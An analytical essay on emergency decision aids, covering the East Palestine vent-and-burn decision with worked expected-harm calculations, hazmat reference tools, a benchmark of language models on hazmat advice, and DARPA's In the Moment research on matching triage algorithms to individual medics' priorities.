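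The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) concludes that Drabick acted on "incomplete and misleading information" from Norfolk Southern officials and contractors, and that the burn was not necessary to prevent a tank car failure. The first finding is more useful for judging the decision, because an unnecessary burn could still have been a sound choice if the best evidence available that day had pointed to an explosion.

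### The railroad's and contractors' reply

Norfolk Southern maintains that the burn was the only way to protect the community from a possible catastrophic explosion. It says the cars had derailed at high speed and sat in burning pools of liquid, and that their pressure relief devices, the valves that let gas out before a tank bursts, were not working. According to the manufacturer's safety data sheet, which the company cites, vinyl chloride could polymerize in such conditions. The company also says that damage and dangerous conditions at the site ruled out alternatives such as putting the cars back on the rails.

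*NTSB issues 31 new recommendations in wake of East Palestine wreck* quotes the railroad's statement to Stephens that the NTSB had "mischaracterized" its reasons as solely polymerization. The railroad is right that a tank can fail in other ways, since fire can weaken steel and raise the pressure without any reaction inside. But the NTSB's conclusion covers a tank car failure from any cause, and cooling is also evidence against those other causes.

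Some of the railroad's other evidence is weaker than it looks. A relief valve that stops releasing gas may have jammed while pressure builds behind it, or it may have closed because the tank cooled and the pressure dropped. Unless one explanation is much more likely than the other, the lack of venting is weak evidence about whether the tank will explode. The safety data sheet established that polymerization was possible, but not that it was probable in those five cars on the third day.

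The contractors dispute how firmly the manufacturer dissented. ABC News' *Norfolk Southern said ahead of the NTSB hearing that railroads will examine vent and burn decisions* quotes a letter to the NTSB from Drew McCarty, president of the contractor Specialized Professional Services. McCarty wrote that Oxy Vinyls' experts at the scene "expressed disagreement and surprise with that Oxy statement from Dallas," which said that no polymerization was occurring. Norfolk Southern also says it received conflicting information from Oxy Vinyls' staff.

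If this account is right, the contractors' fear was more reasonable than the NTSB's findings suggest. But it does not justify leaving the commander uninformed. Someone choosing between a toxic fire and an explosion needs to hear about conflicting advice from the people who know the chemical best.

Norfolk Southern denies withholding the manufacturer's views, saying that Oxy Vinyls' staff were in the same building as the unified command and that nothing stopped them from speaking up. Homendy's account can also be true, because the staff could have been free to talk to a commander who didn't know they existed. The railroad knew about the disagreement and was making the recommendation, so it was best placed to mention it.

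The railroad also says that, about 20 hours before the decision, the unified command heard that a burn might be necessary. That makes the proposal seem less sudden, but it also means the advisers had far longer to prepare the question than the 13 minutes allowed for the final answer. There was time to take more readings and include the manufacturer's experts in the discussion.

Norfolk Southern had a financial interest in the outcome, since it wanted its line open and would face claims for any damage. It says its only motive was the health and safety of the community and responders. The financial interest doesn't disprove this, and an explosion would have been expensive for the railroad too. Oxy Vinyls also had an interest in showing that its product was stable. A commander can't resolve these conflicts of interest during an emergency but can ask for the evidence behind each opinion, especially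 when one adviser stands to gain from a quick solution.

### The probability at which burning becomes the better choice

Ohio's governor, first responders and the hazmat specialists have defended the decision, saying the information they had made an explosion seem imminent. The decision table below shows how much the decision depended on that belief. Its figures are invented. They put harm to health, property and the environment on a single scale and assume that residents have already left.

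| Choice | Harm if an explosion is coming | Harm if no explosion is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Burn now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 200 | 2 |

Burning does the same harm whether or not the tanks are stable, because it pollutes the town and destroys the chemical before any explosion. If the tanks are stable, waiting does little harm, mainly by prolonging the evacuation and keeping the railroad closed. If *p* is the probability that an explosion is coming, the expected harm from waiting is 200*p* + 2(1 − *p*). This equals 20, the harm from burning, when *p* is 18 ÷ 198, or about 9%.

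With these numbers, a commander should burn the cars even if there is a 90% chance they are stable. The officials' defense is therefore strong if one accepts their forecast, because someone who thinks an explosion is probable doesn't need unusual priorities to choose the burn. The NTSB's criticism is consistent with this reasoning, since it concerns the information that made an explosion seem probable.

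The break-even probability depends heavily on the harms, which people may see differently.

| Harm from burning | Harm from an explosion | Break-even probability of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 9% |
| 20 | 100 | 18% |
| 60 | 200 | 29% |
| 60 | 100 | 59% |

A resident who expects years of worry about contaminated soil might put the harm from burning at 60. A complete evacuation might reduce the harm from an explosion to 100, because fewer people would be within range. Someone who accepts both estimates would burn only if an explosion were more likely than not.

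The break-even probability also depends on the commander's risk tolerance. If the commander squares each harm to give disasters extra weight, as in the earlier example of the fire at the river, the probability in the first row falls from 9% to about 1%. An aid using this formula, which is meant to be cautious, would then recommend burning five tank cars of a carcinogen to avoid a 2% chance of an explosion. Telling an aid to "err on the side of safety" doesn't settle whether it should recommend the burn, because the cautious choice depends on whether one has the explosion or the burn in mind as the disaster to avoid.

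### The value of another reading

In the table, waiting is a final choice, but a commander who waits can still burn the cars later. Suppose the probability of an explosion is 20%. Burning now has an expected harm of 20 and waiting indefinitely has one of 41.6, so burning looks better. The commander could also watch the temperature for two more hours, then burn the cars if it rises and leave them alone if it falls.

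Assume that the trend is right 90% of the time, whether or not an explosion is coming. Assume also that if one is coming, there is a 5% chance that it will happen during those two hours. The expected harm can then be worked out in three steps:

1. If an explosion is coming and the tanks survive the two hours, a rising temperature leads to a burn (harm 20) 90% of the time, and a misleading fall leads to the explosion (harm 200) 10% of the time. The average is 38. Including the 5% chance of an explosion during the delay, the expected harm is (0.05 × 200) + (0.95 × 38), or 46.1.
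2. If no explosion is coming, the commander leaves the cars alone (harm 2) 90% of the time and burns them needlessly (harm 20) 10% of the time. The expected harm is 3.8.
3. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives (0.2 × 46.1) + (0.8 × 3.8), or about 12.3.

Waiting two hours therefore reduces the expected harm from 20 to about 12, although burning was the better of the original two choices. Economists call this reduction the value of information. It comes from the chance that the temperature reading will change the decision, so a commander who would burn the cars regardless of the reading would gain nothing by waiting.

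The result depends on how soon an explosion might come. With the other numbers unchanged, the two-hour delay stops being worthwhile if a coming explosion is more than about 29% likely to happen within those two hours. Advisers who want an immediate decision should therefore estimate that chance and explain their estimate. A deadline may reflect the state of the tanks or something else, such as the hours of daylight left for handling explosives. In the second case, the commander could postpone the burn until the next day, but the evacuation would last longer.

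Taking readings can also be dangerous if someone has to walk up to a tank, within range of a possible explosion. The calculation should include that danger, which could rule out the third option at some incidents. At East Palestine, though, the most important readings had already been taken, and telling the commander about them would have endangered nobody.

### What a decision aid would have had to show

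A useful aid would have plotted every temperature reading over time, labeled by car. A single high reading from a tank that has been in a fire is alarming, but a series shows whether the tank is heating or cooling. In the invented example, two hours of falling temperatures reduce the probability of an explosion from 20% to about 3%, well below the break-even point of 9%. The aid should also show where the sensor was, because the steel shell can cool faster than the liquid inside.

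The commander would need to see each expert's estimate next to the readings, with the person's employer and reasons. The aid shouldn't merge the estimates into one number. If the contractors put the chance of an explosion at 60% and the manufacturer put it at 1%, the average would be 30.5%, and the aid would still recommend burning. The manufacturer would need about 86% of the weight to bring the combined figure below 9%. An average would also hide that the two groups disagreed about something they could measure. It would be more useful to ask each group what it expects the temperature to do over the next two hours, and then check.

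The aid would also have to show the risk of waiting as the chance of an explosion in the next hour or two. A commander who hears only "it could explode" can't tell whether there is time for another reading. The specialists may be able to give only a rough range, but even "less than 5% before dark" would have helped someone with 13 minutes to decide.

Harm to residents and the environment is the hardest part to estimate. Officials knew that the burn could release dioxins, long-lasting chemicals that can cause cancer. Residents later reported symptoms including nosebleeds, rashes and hair loss. *NTSB: Norfolk Southern Controlled Burn of Toxic Chemicals in E. Palestine Derailment Unnecessary*, an article on Railfanning.org, cites researchers who found that the chemicals released had affected 16 states. Pollution detectable hundreds of miles away isn't necessarily harmful there, and Norfolk Southern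 says that sampling under federal oversight has consistently shown the town's air and water to be safe. A decision aid could not have predicted all this in February 2023, but it could have shown a range for the harm from burning, so that commanders could see that the burn might cause harm even if it prevented an explosion.

The railroad defends the burn by pointing out that no one died. Homendy answered that "the absence of a fatality or injury doesn't mean the presence of safety." The railroad also says the burn avoided a potential explosion, but blowing the tanks open made it impossible to learn whether they would have exploded if left alone. An audit of such a decision therefore relies on the readings and opinions people recorded beforehand, which is another reason to show them all in one place.

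None of this would have helped if the aid had drawn all its information from the railroad. It would have shown only the contractors' forecast, probably in a more convincing format. People who have data or doubts need to be able to enter them directly. Norfolk Southern is convening a working group on future vent and burn decisions, and has since said that stakeholders should have to voice their concerns directly to the unified command. Such a rule needs no software, and it would probably have helped more at East Palestine than a better model of vinyl chloride.

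The display should be short and prepared early, because a commander with 13 minutes might not be able to absorb a temperature chart, several expert opinions and a list of harms. The 20 hours' notice would have been enough time to prepare it. A more serious worry is that showing every objection could paralyze a command, since someone will object to almost any plan. The commander can use the break-even probability to tell which disputes affect the decision. In the first table, the choice is the same whether the chance of an explosion is 40% or 80%, so the commander can set that dispute aside, but a dispute over whether the chance is 1% or 60% would affect the choice.

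### The guidebook and the plume model

Hazmat commanders already have aids for a different question, which is how far away people should be. The best known is the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, which the US Department of Transportation publishes with its Canadian and Mexican counterparts. A responder looks up the chemical by its name or the four-digit number on the vehicle's placard and finds a short guide to its hazards and the first steps to take. For vinyl chloride, the guide recommends isolating a spill for at least 330 feet in all directions, and for one mile if a rail tank car is involved in a fire.

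The guidebook also marks vinyl chloride with the letter P, which means that it may polymerize violently when heated, but gives no probability. At East Palestine, the marking would have supported the contractors' fear but would not have helped anyone judge whether the reaction had started.

A separate table covers chemicals that are toxic to inhale. It gives protective action distances, within which people downwind should evacuate or shelter indoors. Its developers simulated many releases under varied weather and generally chose a distance long enough for 90% of them. The printed distance is therefore longer than necessary in most incidents and too short in about one in ten.

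Choosing the 90% level implies a judgment about how many times worse one kind of error is than another. Suppose the developers consider moving the boundary out by another 100 feet. The extra distance disrupts people who were already safe in nine incidents out of ten and protects people who were in danger in the tenth. These effects balance if failing to protect someone is nine times as bad as moving someone needlessly. The developers did not necessarily have that ratio in mind, and the calculation assumes that harm grows evenly with distance. But an agency that thinks a missed victim is 100 times as bad as a needless evacuation should want longer distances than those in the book.

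This caution suits the first half hour of an incident, when responders know little. It is less suitable later, when they have measurements from the site. Evacuation has its own dangers, particularly for hospital patients. To use the guidebook, responders must also know what is in the tank. NTSB (2025), a status report on the Board's recommendations from East Palestine, deals with the legibility of placards, which a fire can destroy. Norfolk Southern says it has since made the list of a train's contents immediately available to responders.

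ALOHA (Areal Locations of Hazardous Atmospheres) is a free program from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency that estimates how far a toxic cloud will spread. The user enters the chemical, the weather and details of the leak. ALOHA calculates how fast the chemical escapes and how the wind carries and dilutes it, then draws red, orange and yellow zones where the concentration may exceed chosen limits. With one common set of limits, exposure could be life-threatening in the red zone, cause lasting injury in the orange zone and cause temporary discomfort in the yellow zone.

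When ALOHA has to simplify a calculation, it usually overestimates the danger zone. It also draws lines around the zone to allow for changes in wind direction, and the cloud should stay within them about 95% of the time. Its developers limit its forecasts to one hour and about six miles because the wind becomes too unpredictable beyond that. In very light wind or in a valley that steers the air, the zone can be too large or too small, so commanders can't rely on its edge as a safe boundary.

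ALOHA does not model the smoke and other byproducts of a fire. It could have mapped a leak of unburned vinyl chloride at East Palestine, but not the hydrogen chloride and phosgene from burning it. A commander who used ALOHA to compare the two options would have seen a colored zone for the leak but none for the burn. Burning might then have looked cleaner only because the program could not model its byproducts.

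Neither aid recommends whether to vent and burn. Both build in caution about distance, where the safer choice is usually obvious because people farther away face less exposure. It isn't obvious whether a vent and burn is safer than not doing one, so the same kind of caution can't determine which to choose.

### Language models and hazardous materials

A language model could search the guidebook faster than a responder could by hand and combine it with other information from the scene. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested six models on this kind of work. Its benchmark covers 1,035 hazardous chemicals from the 2024 guidebook and has three parts: converting between different names for a chemical, recommending a response, and answering 865 multiple-choice questions from practice quizzes on hazardous materials.

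For the second part, the researchers asked the models about a sample of 100 chemicals. The questions covered fire, health, public safety, protective clothing, spills and first aid. Another model, GPT-4 Turbo, compared each answer with the guidebook and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1.

| Model | Average score for response advice | Exam questions answered correctly | Average relative error in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
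| GPT-4o | 52.7% | 63.9% | 2.0 |
| Med42 (70B) | 50.8% | 58.0% | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1 (70B) | 50.7% | 60.0% | 5.1 |
| ChemLLM (7B) | 46.3% | 47.3% | 120.0 |
| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 42.7% | 49.0% | 3.8 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 25.2% | 60.0% | 2.8 |

The best model got about 36% of the exam questions wrong. Its score of 52.7% for advice is harder to interpret because answers could earn half marks. It could mean that nearly every answer was partly right, or that about half were perfect and the rest were wrong. The difference would matter to a commander because an incomplete list of protective clothing is easier to catch than a confident instruction to use water on a chemical that reacts with it.

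The models also had trouble identifying chemicals from the names people use in an emergency. They averaged 91.7% when converting between formal notations, but only 60.5% when the task involved common names, synonyms or placard numbers. Training on chemistry or medicine did not reliably help.

The last column of the table measures errors in distances, times and volumes. For each number, the researchers divided the size of the error by the correct value, then averaged the results. If the correct distance is 330 feet and a model recommends 990 feet, the relative error is 2. Surana and colleagues call the measure "cautiousness", but it doesn't distinguish distances that are too long from those that are too short. An underestimate can never have a relative error above 1, so averages of 2 or more must come from large overestimates. A program that always answered "zero feet" would have a relative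 error of 1 and beat all six models. Anyone choosing a model for emergency use should count dangerous underestimates separately and state how much weight each kind of error gets relative to the other.

These results are weak evidence about the models available in late 2026, because all six tested models date from 2024 or earlier and much stronger ones have replaced them. The models also answered the response questions from memory, without the guidebook. A practical tool would retrieve the relevant guide and quote its distances, which should prevent many of the numerical errors. The test is therefore better evidence against relying on a model's memory than against using language models in hazmat response at all.

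Even a perfect score would not show that a model could have helped at East Palestine, because the benchmark grades answers against the guidebook. A model would earn full marks for repeating the guidebook's warning that vinyl chloride can polymerize, as the contractors said. A more relevant test would give the model falling temperatures, a silent relief valve and two groups of experts who disagree. Researchers could then see whether it reports the disagreement and recommends another reading, or simply recommends the burn.

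## Matching triage algorithms to individual medics: DARPA's In the Moment program

Medics sorting casualties can agree on every fact and still disagree about whom to treat first, whereas the experts at East Palestine disagreed about a fact that temperature readings could have helped settle. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started the In the Moment (ITM) program to find out whether software can make these choices the way a particular medic would. If it can, an agency could set a decision aid to one person's priorities instead of negotiating a single set of weights for everyone.

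### Why match an algorithm to a person

Triage means deciding the order in which to treat patients when there are too few staff or supplies to treat everyone at once. Developers usually test AI against known correct answers. The program's call for proposals, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), argues that this method fails in "difficult domains", where trusted experts disagree and there is no right answer. Its examples are combat triage, first response and disaster relief. DARPA proposed to judge AI in these domains by how closely its choices match those of trusted people, and by whether such people would delegate decisions to it.

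The call describes two possible uses. Soldiers with little medical training could rely on software modeled on a group of highly experienced medics. The senior surgeon at a combat hospital could also have software tuned to how that surgeon makes decisions, since the surgeon would probably be responsible for its actions. In both cases the software would act "off the loop", meaning that no human would make the difficult decisions alongside it. That goes beyond a decision aid, but the same methods could rank options for an incident commander.

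DARPA did not write one set of weights into the software because a military commander's intent can change during a mission. Developers of self-driving cars, by contrast, can fix the value of each risk in advance because traffic rules rarely change. Wildfire agencies' priorities also change, though more slowly, as the federal return to full suppression showed.

DARPA (2023) assigned Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the algorithms, and CACI to run the evaluation. The call for proposals barred the evaluator from also building the algorithms or measuring how people decide, so that no team would evaluate its own work.

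### Turning a medic's choices into a target

The researchers start by giving medics short scenarios with a forced choice, which they call probes. Each probe should reveal a decision-maker attribute, a measurable trait that predicts how someone chooses when experts disagree. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present results for four attributes:

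- **Merit focus** is how far someone prioritizes patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus** is how far someone prioritizes patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
- **Personal safety** is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage may be dangerous.
- **Search or stay** is how far someone prioritizes looking for more casualties over treating the ones already found.

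Search or stay comes closest to an incident commander's work, because a commander at a collapsed building also has to divide people between searching and treating. Personal safety transfers less well because it concerns danger to the medic, while a commander mostly decides how much danger other people will face. Someone who accepts risks to themselves may also be more cautious with a crew.

An attribute score also differs from the weights in earlier examples because it rates a person from low to high without specifying trade-offs, such as how much worse a stranger's injuries must be before a medic leaves a colleague to treat the stranger.

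The researchers have to summarize a medic's answers to build a target for the software. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, first tried a single number for each attribute. Even when they wrote decisions to match a target perfectly, the scores mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1. They then switched to a probability distribution, a curve showing how often the medic leans each way. This distinguishes a medic who always leans moderately toward saving the most lives from one who does so strongly in some cases and not at all in others.

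Estimating a reliable curve requires many answers. Cohn and colleagues estimated that they needed 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario, but one study used about 12 per attribute and the next used six. If a medic would favor the larger group of casualties in 70% of such cases, there is about a one-in-four chance that the medic will choose it in three or fewer of six probes and appear neutral or inclined the other way. The estimate's typical error is 19 percentage points with six probes and 7 with 40. Smoothing the answers into a curve makes them easier to compare but doesn't add the information that more probes would provide.

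### Steering a model with instructions

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes the program's early work on language models. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, four of which differ substantively from those in the later set.

| Attribute | What a high value means | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Following the rules even when that seems wasteful | 3 |
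| Fairness | Treating people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Preferring actions with a narrower range of outcomes | 8 |
| Continuing care | Staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favoring patients with more moral merit | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Trying to save the most people | 21 |

The researchers steered the models by adding instructions that defined an attribute and described how someone high or low in it behaves. This needs no retraining, so a user could change the setting between missions. Developers can also steer a model by telling it how serious each kind of error is, which these instructions did not do.

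A second technique, weighted self-consistency, corrects for the model's leanings. The program prompts the model five times with the instruction for a high value and five times with the instruction for a low value. Each choice gains a point when the model picks it under the desired instruction and loses a point when the model picks it under the opposite one. Suppose the target is high fairness. Under the high-fairness instruction, the model picks patient A three times and patient B twice. Under the low-fairness instruction, it picks A all five times. A scores −2 and B scores +2, so the program chooses B. The model evidently leans toward A under either instruction, and it picked B only when the instruction called for high fairness.

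The instructions raised the accuracy of the best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, from 49% to 80% on high targets and from 51% to 76% on low ones. Weighted self-consistency raised these figures to 83% and 86%. Falcon, a smaller model, barely improved.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with labels that the scenario's author assigned and at least one other researcher reviewed. It doesn't show that the model chose as any real medic would. Some labels are also open to dispute. In one scenario, a medic with an inexperienced assistant faces six casualties. Working together would give all six a moderate chance of survival, while splitting up would give three a high chance and three a low chance. Hu and colleagues label splitting up as the risk-averse choice.

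If all six casualties have a 50% chance of survival when the medics work together, and three have a 90% chance and three a 10% chance when the medics split up, an average of three people survive either way. The chance that at most one survives is 11% if the medics work together and 2% if they split up, so splitting up fits the researchers' definition of "risk-averse". But a medic might equally call it reckless to leave three people with a 10% chance each. An aid set to "risk-averse" would then advise that medic to take the option they consider riskier.

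*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by outside researchers, revised the scenarios and expanded them to 200, citing the set's small size and "frequent alignment errors". On the revised set, GPT-4o with a simple majority vote reached 89% on high targets but only 49.5% on low ones. The paper's own method, which has the model list and weigh the relevant factors before choosing, raised the low figure to 68%. These models are old, and newer ones may follow instructions better. But with a gap like this, a medic whose priorities differ from the model's defaults would get a poorer match than one whose priorities are close to them.

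### The injured thief

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes software that Kitware then built to compare steered and unsteered models side by side. The user picks a scenario, a language model and a target such as high moral desert, and sees both choices with the reasons the model generated.

In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. With no target set, Mistral 7B, a small language model, chose to treat the thief first because of those injuries. When only the target was changed, to high moral desert, it chose the person who had tried to stop the thief, on the grounds that this person had more moral merit.

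Across the 2024 scenarios, instructions raised Mistral's average accuracy from 50% to 75%. The researchers scored the unsteered model's answers once against the high target and once against the low one. A model that gives the same answer both times is right exactly once, so the 50% doesn't mean that the unsteered model was guessing. Three of the four general-purpose models that Ravichandran and colleagues tested reached about 75% with instructions, including one with 70 billion parameters. Some results for single attributes rest on very few answers. Mistral's 83% for protocol focus, for example, is five correct answers out of six, from three scenarios with two targets each.

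### Scoring the options

Kitware later stopped asking the language model to choose. Kitware (2025) explains that earlier methods lacked fine control and suffered from the models' own biases. In the newer approach, by Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, the model only rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, from 0 to 1, after reading five similar examples. A fixed formula then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target:

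*d* = √[Σⱼ (*s*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ)²]

Here *s*ⱼ is the option's rating on attribute *j*, *t*ⱼ is the person's target, and the program selects the option with the smallest distance *d*. Suppose the model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 for merit focus and treating the other person first at 0.9. For a medic with a target of 0.7, the distances are 0.6 and 0.2, so the program selects treating the other person first. For a medic with a target of 0.3, it selects treating the thief first.

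This makes a recommendation easier to check, because a medic who dislikes it can see whether the ratings or the target produced it. But the formula would give the same answer every time to a medic with a target of 0.55, who favors merit in only slightly more than half of such cases. It also counts only the attributes in the target. If the thief were bleeding to death and the other person had a sprained wrist, the merit ratings wouldn't change, and neither would the choice unless the formula also included medical need. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports adding a step that predicts which attributes are relevant to a decision. That should keep merit out of cases where it is irrelevant, but someone still has to decide how much merit can outweigh a worse injury.

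### The alignment score

An alignment score measures how closely the software's pattern of choices resembles the person's. Cohn and colleagues compared the two distributions with a formula called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ ÷ *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ ÷ *m*ᵢ)

The person makes choices of type *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the software does so with probability *q*ᵢ, and *m*ᵢ is the average of the two. The result is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with nothing in common. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score that rises with alignment.

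Suppose a medic favors the larger group of casualties in 80% of cases. A program that does so in 60% of cases has a divergence of about 0.03 and scores 0.97. A program with the opposite priorities, favoring the larger group in only 20% of cases, has a divergence of 0.28 and still scores 0.72. A score of 0.72 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a badly matched program would get.

The score can also miss disagreement about individual patients when it compares only overall patterns. If a medic favors the larger group in half the cases and the software favors it in the other half, their patterns match perfectly even though they disagree about every case.

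### Whether alignment leads to trust

DARPA defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the software. Early evidence on whether alignment increases trust was mixed. In a trial with 32 military and civilian medical workers, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between the two. They then ran another study with clearer scenarios and added scores for injury severity. This time, alignment with people's preference for saving the most lives predicted trust, but alignment with their preference for patients likely to recover good functioning did not.

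The researchers then rescored the same answers by comparing them with those of a larger calibration group. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. The new scoring may well be better, but researchers who try another method after a disappointing result are more likely to find a pattern by chance. A new group of participants would provide a fairer test.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from a study of 263 people with no medical training. Participants trusted an unseen decision-maker more when it had made the same kind of choice as they had. The correlation was 0.15 among people recruited on Reddit and 0.22 among those recruited through Amazon's online task marketplace. It was unclear whether explanations also raised trust.

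The strongest evidence comes from military medical personnel. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions from a closely aligned model, a poorly aligned one and a baseline with no target. Participants rated how much they trusted each model.

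The aligned models matched their targets significantly better than the baseline, both on each of the four attributes and when the target combined all four attributes of an actual participant. The results held across language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek. Steering a model toward a measured profile therefore works, at least for these attributes and scenarios.

Alignment predicted trust, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. These correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak. Alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust (0.22 squared), and the rest must come from other sources, such as some participants giving everyone higher ratings. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two ratings picked at random, the one for the better-aligned model will show more trust about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if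 there were no link.

When participants had to choose between the aligned model and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This is compatible with a weak correlation because a medic who trusts two models almost equally can still pick the slightly better match every time, and comparing two models removes the effect of differences in how generously people rate.

Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes DARPA's 85% goal as the proportion of human decisions that people delegate to AI, but DARPA's call defines it as a preference for the aligned algorithm over a baseline algorithm. A participant who had to choose between the two algorithms might have preferred to keep the decision or give it to a colleague.

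McVay and colleagues also tested whether the attribute scores predict behavior in a virtual-reality emergency, a less restricted setting. They report effects on the order of treatment, evacuation decisions, the priority tags medics put on casualties, how close participants stayed and how they responded to a threat. This is a better test than additional written questions, but the presentation doesn't give effect sizes.

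### Trust is not a patient outcome

None of these measures shows whether more patients would live. DARPA chose to measure trust because it saw no correct answers to test against, which is reasonable for a choice between two patients with equal injuries. But most triage also involves facts, such as whether a patient is bleeding internally, and software can get those wrong.

Suppose a medic faces 100 decisions. All experts would agree on 90 of them, and the other 10 depend on priorities. Program A matches the medic on nine of those 10 but gets eight of the 90 wrong, while Program B matches on five of the 10 and gets two of the 90 wrong. By the medic's own standards, A makes nine bad decisions and B makes seven, but a test of only the 10 disputed decisions would favor A. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that, in general, rational delegation depends on an agent's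 accuracy and available actions as well as its values. A trial of aligned triage software should therefore report medical errors alongside trust.

### The UK trials and the move to cyber defense

British scientists used the program's methods in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Airborne medics from 16 Medical Regiment took part, according to ParaData, a site on the history of British airborne forces. A UK government news story, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026), describes the procedure. The researchers measured participants' merit focus, affiliation focus and preferences about quality and quantity of life, first at a desk and then in virtual reality. The participants then reviewed the choices of a "medic" who was either aligned or misaligned with them, and decided whether they would delegate to him or her. The researchers told them only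 afterwards that the medic was an AI.

DARPA's call sensibly recommends hiding the AI so that feelings about machines don't influence judgments of the decisions. But such a trial can't show whether medics would delegate to something they knew was a machine. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans for life-and-death decisions and another in which people preferred to delegate to AI, so telling medics could make them more or less willing to delegate. The government's story gives no results, and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory does not appear to have published any as of early December 2026.

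In the United States, the program is moving away from emergencies. DARPA originally planned to focus the second phase on mass-casualty triage, but Kitware reports that the phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity. Defenders have to balance keeping data secret and accurate with keeping systems available. Disconnecting a hospital's server, for example, might stop a data thief but also lock doctors out of patient records. In this phase, researchers could use simulated attacks to measure how much damage each choice allowed, and so test whether matching a person's priorities makes the results better or worse. Kitware also lists emergency response as a possible use, but an incident commander's aid would need new scenarios and attributes, particularly for danger to crews.

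### When a medic's priorities are wrong

Some attributes describe behavior that medical ethics or law may forbid. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another. A medic who treats a lightly injured colleague before a dying prisoner violates that rule, and software that copies the medic would too. Hu and colleagues classed favoring one's own group as a lack of fairness.

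It matters whether the attribute breaks ties or overrides medical need. The British trials described affiliation focus as a preference between patients with comparable injuries. In the scenario with the thief, moral merit overrode more serious injuries. A single score for merit focus could combine both kinds of choice unless the probes test them separately.

The program's defenders can answer that DARPA can measure a bias without endorsing it. DARPA wanted attributes that people could understand and use to choose a suitable decision-maker for each situation. A commander who knows that a profile favors its own unit can reject it or set that attribute to zero, which is hard to do with a human medic whose bias nobody has measured. DARPA also planned for a policy team to provide ethical and legal guidance and draft a way of certifying triage algorithms.

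These are good safeguards, but the program's measure of success works against them. A medic who favors colleagues will probably prefer a model that does the same, and the evaluation would count that preference as a success. Legal limits therefore need to be separate from the matching. The software could first remove every option that law or medical policy forbids, then use a personal profile to choose among the rest.

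Casualties also have an interest in whether triage software is matched to individual medics, although nobody measures their attributes. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, people more often credited autonomous technology than humans with being unbiased. Software that copied a medic's favoritism would lose that advantage. The order of treatment could also depend on whose profile the hospital had loaded that day. It already depends on who is on duty, but a hospital that installed such software would be choosing to keep a difference it could have removed.

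### Whether a profile lasts

A profile is useful only if the person's priorities stay much the same between the questionnaire and the emergency. The wildfire surveys give reason to doubt this, since question wording strongly affected managers' choices. A medic might also answer differently after a night without sleep or the death of a friend.

Cohn and colleagues reply that behavior varies while the underlying attribute stays stable. Someone who wants throughout to save the most lives may first treat the patients most likely to survive, then turn to the critical ones once enough people are safe. They add that a distribution allows for some variation, and the virtual-reality results suggest that scores measured at a desk carry over to a more realistic setting.

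The reply is plausible, but if researchers can attribute every change in behavior to the circumstances, no behavior could show that the attribute itself had changed. A better test would measure the same medics again after several months and after an exhausting exercise, using enough probes to distinguish real change from sampling error. Until someone does this, users should be able to review and correct a profile shortly before relying on it. DARPA's call describes a similar session, in which the hospital's senior surgeon works through questions with the algorithm.

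### Whether an aid should mirror its user

Even an aid that perfectly matches its user may be a poor adviser. People ask for advice partly to learn what they have missed, and an aid built to choose as they do will seldom recommend anything different. Its agreement would also feel like a second opinion while adding little new evidence, which could worsen automation bias. At East Palestine, an aid tuned to the commander's first reaction would not have given him the opposing view he needed.

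The objection is weaker when the software acts in someone's absence. A surgeon who has to sleep wants a substitute to follow their priorities, just as an incident commander wants a deputy to follow the agreed objectives. DARPA designed the program for this kind of delegation. But Kitware also says its AI "supports human judgment rather than overriding it", which describes an adviser, and an adviser that always agrees with the user provides little support.

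One reply is that the software should copy a person's considered judgment rather than their snap decisions. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of AI that mirrors human reasoning, describes a system that decides as its user would want to if the user had enough time and information. Such an aid could correct a tired commander's oversight and still respect the commander's priorities. However, researchers would have to measure those considered judgments. Cohn and colleagues collected answers under uncertainty and time pressure, which may capture reactions that a person would later want to correct.

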